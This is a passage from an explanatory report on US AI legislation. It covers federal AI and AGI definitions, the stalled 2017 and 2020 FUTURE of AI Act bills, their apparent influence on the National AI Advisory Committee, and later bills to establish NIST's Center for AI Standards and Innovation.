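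As Dalton writes, section 238(g) does not by itself bind agencies outside the Department of Defense, but the budget office's memorandum extends its use to civilian agencies. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the National AI Initiative Act, says the 2022 law and the memorandum cite the older definition "incorrectly". That seems too strong for the 2022 law, since Congress had already enacted the newer definition and was free to choose the older one. But he has a point about the confusion, because the same program could count as AI under one federal policy and as ordinary software under another.

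### AGI then and now

In the 2016 report, officials estimated that AGI was at least decades away and very unlikely within 20 years. They were wary of optimism, noting that a 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade took 40 years to come true. They concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost the same either way. Weaver did not expect AGI soon either, so he thought the bill's separate definition of it was "nice but unnecessary".

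Those timelines now look much too long. Weitzel quotes a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Members of Congress have begun to plan for AGI, mostly in defense bills. According to DefenseScoop, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a version of the fiscal 2026 defense act that would require the Pentagon to set up a high-level committee on AGI and other advanced AI by 1 April 2026. In March 2026, With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) listed proposals for the next defense act, including one to add China's progress toward AGI to an annual report on its military and another to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

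Other proposals would need a workable definition. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had co-sponsored the AI JOBS Act in 2018, announced an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. In its report on his plan, MeriTalk described AGI as AI that can match a human at any task without direction, a definition closer to the 2016 report's than to the bill's. In June 2026 Representative Brad Sherman proposed the U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* for the defense bill. It would extend a legal term to AI that may be able to cause a widespread loss of human control, or that shows signs of self-awareness or ambition.

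The bill's AGI definition would be a poor model for such laws. A system could be dangerous long before it matched people in emotional and social behavior, and its developer could argue that the definition's phrase "notional future" excluded any system already in operation.

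## Why the bill stalled, and whether it led to the National AI Advisory Committee

The 2017 bill died in committee in both chambers. A different bill legally created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the President on AI. The 2017 bill's Senate sponsors still say that their bill created NAIAC. They have a fair claim to have helped shape the committee, because several of its duties closely match the wording of their bill.

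### How the bill died

ProPublica lists no action on S. 2217 after 12 December 2017, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. In the House, H.R. 4625 went to a subcommittee on digital commerce three days after its introduction and to a subcommittee on research and technology on 22 May 2018, the last action on record. Two more members, one from each party, joined the bill's six original cosponsors. No committee held a markup, and both bills expired when the 115th Congress ended on 3 January 2019.

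Nobody in Congress seems to have publicly explained why the bill stalled. In a column, Berge blamed slow AI legislation on how little members understood the technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018.

Party control probably did more to stall the bill than the number of committees reviewing it. Republicans ran both chambers, and the two lead sponsors, Cantwell and Delaney, were Democrats. Cantwell was not yet the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. She held that post by 2020, when the committee approved a new version of the bill nine weeks after she introduced it. The House bill's six committees may have slowed it, since each had a claim to review part of the text, but the Senate bill went to only one committee and didn't move either.

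The sponsors also had no larger bill to attach theirs to, whereas Stefanik could attach her national security commission to the annual defense act. Once the act created that commission, a second AI panel may have seemed less urgent.

### The 2020 version

Cantwell, Young and Markey tried again on 20 May 2020 with S. 3771. According to *The FUTURE of AI Act* (2020), a summary of the new bill by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, the Secretary of Commerce would again have appointed 19 voting members. They would have reported to Congress within 18 months of the committee's establishment, whereas the 2017 bill counted the deadline from enactment.

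The *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* also covered more topics than the 2017 bill. Its topics include smart cities and individual civil rights, including whether some uses of AI should face "additional controls, oversight, or limitations".

Olson introduced a House version, H.R. 7559, on 9 July with Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat. According to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020), the director of the National Science Foundation would have set up the committee, which would have advised the President instead of the Secretary of Commerce. The House sent this bill only to its Science Committee. One purpose of the redesign may have been to avoid the other five committees, but the bill still died in the Science Committee.

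The Senate version got further. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Approves Eight Bills, Seven Nominations* (2020) records that the committee approved it by voice vote on 22 July with three amendments, one from Cantwell and two from Rick Scott, a Florida Republican. One of Scott's amendments removed travel expenses for the advisory committee's members, and another amendment barred the federal government from paying them for their service. Members might then have had to pay their own way to at least two meetings a year, which a large company could afford more easily than a small civil rights group.

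When the senators introduced the bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Promote Development And Understanding of Artificial* (2020) listed the same four areas of concern as in 2017: jobs, privacy, competitiveness and bias. On the day of the markup, the committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee* (2020) added a fifth, the use of AI in law enforcement and security.

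Industry groups supported the bill. Quaadman (2020), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *200721 Artificial Intelligence Legislation Senate Commerce*, expressed "strong support" for it and a companion measure on AI research. BSA (2020) also welcomed both bills, as it had the FUTURE of AI Act in 2018.

The full Senate never voted on S. 3771. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020) lists no action on the bill after the committee approved it, and the bill died when the 116th Congress ended in January 2021.

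### Did the sponsors create NAIAC?

Neither the 2017 bill nor the 2020 version became law. Congress created NAIAC in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act, enacted on 1 January 2021 as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021. Cantwell nevertheless said at a committee meeting in July 2024 that legislation she and Young had introduced in 2020 "was passed into law", according to a Forbes transcript. In 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global* also said the senators' "original FUTURE of AI Act" had "created" NAIAC.

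Two later bills are more likely sources of the committee's name and basic structure than the FUTURE of AI Act. LegiScan's *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act* describes a House bill from April 2019 that proposed a "National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee" to advise the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A month later, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), numbered S. 1558, included a committee with the same name. That committee would have advised the same office, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*.

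Section 5104 most closely follows H.R. 6216, the House's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, and repeats large parts of it word for word. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 6216 on 12 March 2020, ten weeks before Cantwell introduced S. 3771. Its cosponsors included Olson and McNerney, who also backed the 2020 House version of the FUTURE of AI Act.

| | 2017 bill | 2020 Senate version | H.R. 6216, as introduced | Section 5104, as enacted |
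|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce |
| Members | 19 voting members, with seats for each sector | 19 voting members from a range of sectors | No set number | No set number |
| Whom it advises | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | President and a new AI Initiative Office | President and a new AI Initiative Office |
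| Reporting | One report, within 540 days of enactment | One report, within 18 months of the committee's establishment | Within a year, then at least every three years | Within a year, then at least every three years |

The 2017 bill came 16 months before the earliest of these rivals, but that alone is weak evidence that it led to the National AI Advisory Committee. The government already had about a thousand advisory committees, so others could have thought of one for AI independently.

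The wording is better evidence. H.R. 6216 gave the committee nine duties, mostly about how well the new federal AI programme was working. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, which contains section 5104, lists thirteen. The four additions all have close counterparts in the 2017 bill:

- the workforce, including the use of AI for training and the effects of "technological displacement"
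- simpler government operations in "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery", the same four areas in the same order
- accountability and legal rights, including who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law
- opportunities for different parts of the country, including rural communities

Congress also added "the compatibility of international regulations", another phrase from the 2017 bill, to an existing duty on international cooperation. It moved the power to appoint members from Energy to Commerce, as Cantwell had wanted. So many matches can hardly be a coincidence. The texts don't show who made the changes, but Cantwell was well placed to ask for them as the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

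Section 5104 also requires a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement, which H.R. 6216 did not have when Johnson introduced it. The subcommittee may have come partly from the July 2020 markup. Scott's amendments did not concern policing, so Cantwell's amendment is the most likely source of the fifth topic in the Senate bill. But the idea may predate the markup, since LegiScan lists law enforcement among the subjects of the House version, which Olson had introduced 13 days earlier. The civil rights topic in S. 3771 is a closer match for the subcommittee. Its question about "additional controls, oversight, or limitations" reappears in section 5104, with the first two nouns swapped, as a question about facial recognition. The subcommittee therefore probably draws on the 2020 version, whether or not it came from the markup.

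Congress left out parts of the 2017 design. Section 5104 reserves no seats for labor organizations. Bias and privacy were two of the 2017 bill's four priorities, but in Section 5104 those words appear only in the law enforcement subcommittee's duties. The full committee can still take up both subjects under its duty to consider ethical, legal and societal issues. Congress also replaced the sponsors' definition of AI with the one in H.R. 6216, although Cantwell (2020), in *Opening Statement for July 22, 2020 Mark-Up*, had presented the definitions as one of the two main things her bill would do.

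By September 2020, industry groups had chosen to back H.R. 6216. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the Chamber's technology center, BSA and two other trade groups asked the leaders of the Armed Services Committees to put text "identical or sufficiently similar" to that bill into the final defense act. They wanted at least five years of authorized funding and a framework for managing AI risks. They also supported an advisory committee, but did not mention the FUTURE of AI Act, which the Chamber and BSA had endorsed seven weeks earlier. H.R. 6216 was the practical choice because the House defense bill already contained a version of it.

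### What NAIAC has done

The law called for NAIAC's first report by 1 January 2022. The committee did not meet until May 2022. It published the report, which contained 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, in May 2023, about 16 months late. This delay suggests that the 2017 bill's timetable was unrealistic. If the bill's 540-day limit had applied to NAIAC, the report would have been due in late June 2022, about seven weeks after the committee's first meeting.

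The law enforcement subcommittee took on the narrower subject of how federal police agencies disclose their use of AI. In May 2024 NAIAC was preparing to recommend that these agencies report publicly each year on how they use riskier kinds, such as facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US AI Advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use by federal*. Agencies already had to list their AI systems for the White House budget office, so the proposal would have extended an existing duty, which made it easier to adopt than a new programme.

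Two months later the subcommittee drafted NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology in* (2024) for the full committee to review. The subcommittee's members included an assistant police chief from Miami, the head of AI at the software company Palantir, a law professor, and the director of the technology institute at the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions. Labor was therefore represented, although the law reserved no seat for it.

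It is hard to find a NAIAC recommendation that clearly changed federal policy. The best-documented case is a proposal for international research collaboration, which Cantwell and Young say they took from NAIAC and put into a later bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. This shows NAIAC influenced the two senators most interested in its success, but a change at an agency would be stronger evidence.

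NAIAC appears to have been inactive since January 2025, when President Trump returned to office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, listed no upcoming meetings. NIST was still accepting nominations and told people to email for a list of current members. It also said that members might advise on topics in the administration's AI Action Plan, so officials may intend to use the committee again.

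The committee still exists in law because Congress exempted it from the usual rule that an advisory committee ends after two years unless the government renews it. But section 5104 sets no minimum number of meetings, whereas the 2017 bill required at least two in person and six by video each year. The 2017 bill was better designed on this point, because a Commerce Secretary who let the committee stop meeting would have been ignoring a clear legal duty.

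### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Cantwell and Young have since shifted their legislative focus from studying AI to testing it. In April 2024 they and seven other senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178. It would have given a firm legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST that developed voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced AI models.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, attacked the 2024 bill at its markup. He said that large AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government, and end up with rules that protect them from competition. Cantwell had opened the meeting by saying that the bill put no new requirements on companies, but Cruz feared that agencies would later make the voluntary standards compulsory. That could happen, but it would take a further decision by the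 agencies or Congress.

The committee voted 14 to 12 against a Cruz amendment to ban compulsory environmental assessments of AI, and by the same margin against another to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. Young voted for both, although he was one of the bill's sponsors. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, according to Hill Heat's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (2024). Cantwell did not formally report the bill to the Senate until 18 December (U.S. Senate, 2024), and it went no further before that Congress ended about two weeks later.

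Young introduced a new version on 26 February 2026, with Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would require NIST to establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 90 days. NIST already has a center of that name, so the bill would mainly establish it in law. CAISI would help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI systems. It would also support red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The bill would also set up prize competitions, public datasets, an international coalition on standards and, with the national laboratories, facilities for testing AI.

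This bill is much more practical than the 2017 one, which would have paid for little more than meetings and a report. It also deals directly with dangerous uses of AI, which the 2017 bill left to the committee's discretion. Like the earlier bill, it relies on voluntary cooperation from companies. It uses the definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act instead of Cantwell and Young's own.

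The bill includes less on the social questions Markey raised in 2017, and he is not a sponsor. Of the 17 functions it lists for CAISI, only one, a list of high-priority occupations for training, is about workers. The list does not include bias or privacy. In the sponsors' announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, urged Congress to follow the bill with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families. Another supporter, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, said that Britain's equivalent of CAISI has ten times the staff and funding.

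The Senate referred the 2026 bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Young introduced it. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Congress could still write CAISI into law through another bill, as it did with the advisory committee in January 2021. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363 and adopted an amendment that would have CAISI assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Ted Lieu, an original cosponsor of the 2017 bill, has also drafted House legislation with a section on CAISI.
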